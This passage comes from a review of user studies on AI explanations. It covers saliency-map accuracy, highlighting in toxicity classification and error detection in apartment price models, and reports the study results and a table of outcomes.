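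With only four or five people per group, these results are suggestive at best. Much of the extra material also described how the system worked in general rather than listing more of the features behind one recommendation. But every participant at some point filled a gap by assuming the recommender had information it didn't, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though every group had a full list of the features it used.

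*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies compared saliency methods whose maps differed in sparsity and appearance as well as in accuracy. Accuracy and length therefore need separate tests. The 2026 study kept the appearance constant and changed only where the highlight fell.

In one study, researchers showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one stretch, 15% of the curve, contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted the stretch but didn't show which class it indicated. The researchers shifted the highlight for some groups, so that it overlapped the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Their accuracy was 69% with full overlap, 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%,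 when guessing would give 50%. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive.

Even with a short and fully accurate map, many people were close to guessing. Only 14 of the 51 people who saw these maps could name the pattern the AI used. The maps showed where to look, but people still had to work out what mattered there. A shifted highlight marks the wrong stretch as well as missing part of the right one, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of omission alone.

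*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a control group that received saliency maps computed from the image without using the classifier. These people were worse at predicting the classifier's output than people who had no explanation.

Adding the right kind of information can improve people's predictions. In the structured attention graph study, people who saw several minimal sets and the effect of removing patches did much better than those who saw a single heat map. *CoAX* (2026) reports a related result from computer models that simulate how people use explanations. As the number of attributes in each example grew, simulated understanding fell without an explanation but rose with attribution scores. This result needs to be confirmed in an experiment with real people before anyone relies on it.

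### Catching the model's errors

An explanation that helps people predict a model's output doesn't necessarily help them notice its mistakes. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models in the study priced it far too high because they added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see a model's workings corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

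The researchers attributed this to information overload. They also suspected that people who had just predicted the model's overly high price stuck too closely to it. In another experiment with 800 people, they dropped the prediction step and used only the two-feature model. People who saw its workings still corrected the price less than people who didn't. When a message warned everyone that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, the difference disappeared.

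Two numbers seem unlikely to overload anyone. They may instead have drawn people's attention to bathrooms and floor area, and away from bedrooms, which the two-feature model ignored. In the earlier experiments, the number of features in the model had no strong effect on error detection, so cutting eight features to two didn't solve the problem. Asking people for their own estimates before showing them the model may have helped more. In the experiment that did this, seeing the model's workings no longer made people worse at correcting its errors.

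*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) comes closest to testing whether a minimal explanation helps people catch errors. The researchers asked 480 people to judge how many others would find a comment toxic, on a four-point scale from a small minority to a large majority. They chose many comments that their model got wrong, so that participants couldn't succeed just by trusting it.

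Full highlighting marked every passage the model classified as toxic. Partial highlighting marked only the passage that best supported the prediction, and keyword highlighting marked single words that a simpler model associated with toxicity. The comment stayed visible throughout. The table gives percentages of all answers.

| Help | Correct | Toxicity rated too low | Toxicity rated too high | Seconds per comment |
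|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 10.2 |
| Full highlighting only | 51.4 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Prediction and full highlighting | 52.4 | 33.7 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| Prediction and partial highlighting | 52.6 | 35.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8 | 34.6 | 13.5 | 9.9 |

Adding full highlighting to the prediction saved people almost two seconds per comment but didn't make them more accurate. Reducing the highlights to one passage made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or either kind of error. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, since it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Full and partial highlighting were also identical for any comment with only one marked passage, which makes a difference harder to detect.

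Showing people highlights without the model's prediction changed the kind of mistake they made. They rated toxicity too low in 35.3% of answers, compared with 27.6% without help ($p = 0.004$). The model tended to leave comments unmarked if it classified them as harmless, so people may have taken a lack of highlights as a sign that a comment was harmless. That would be the same misreading of unmarked features that Alqaraawi and colleagues worried about. In their study, people expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

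A small study suggests that showing details gradually may work better than leaving them out. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) divided 32 people into four groups, who read either a summary or a detailed account of the data behind a real-estate recommender, all at once or in steps. People preferred the summaries, but those who read the details in steps wrote the best critiques of the system and reported about as much mental effort as the summary readers. The detailed account was not consistently better than a summary when shown all at once.
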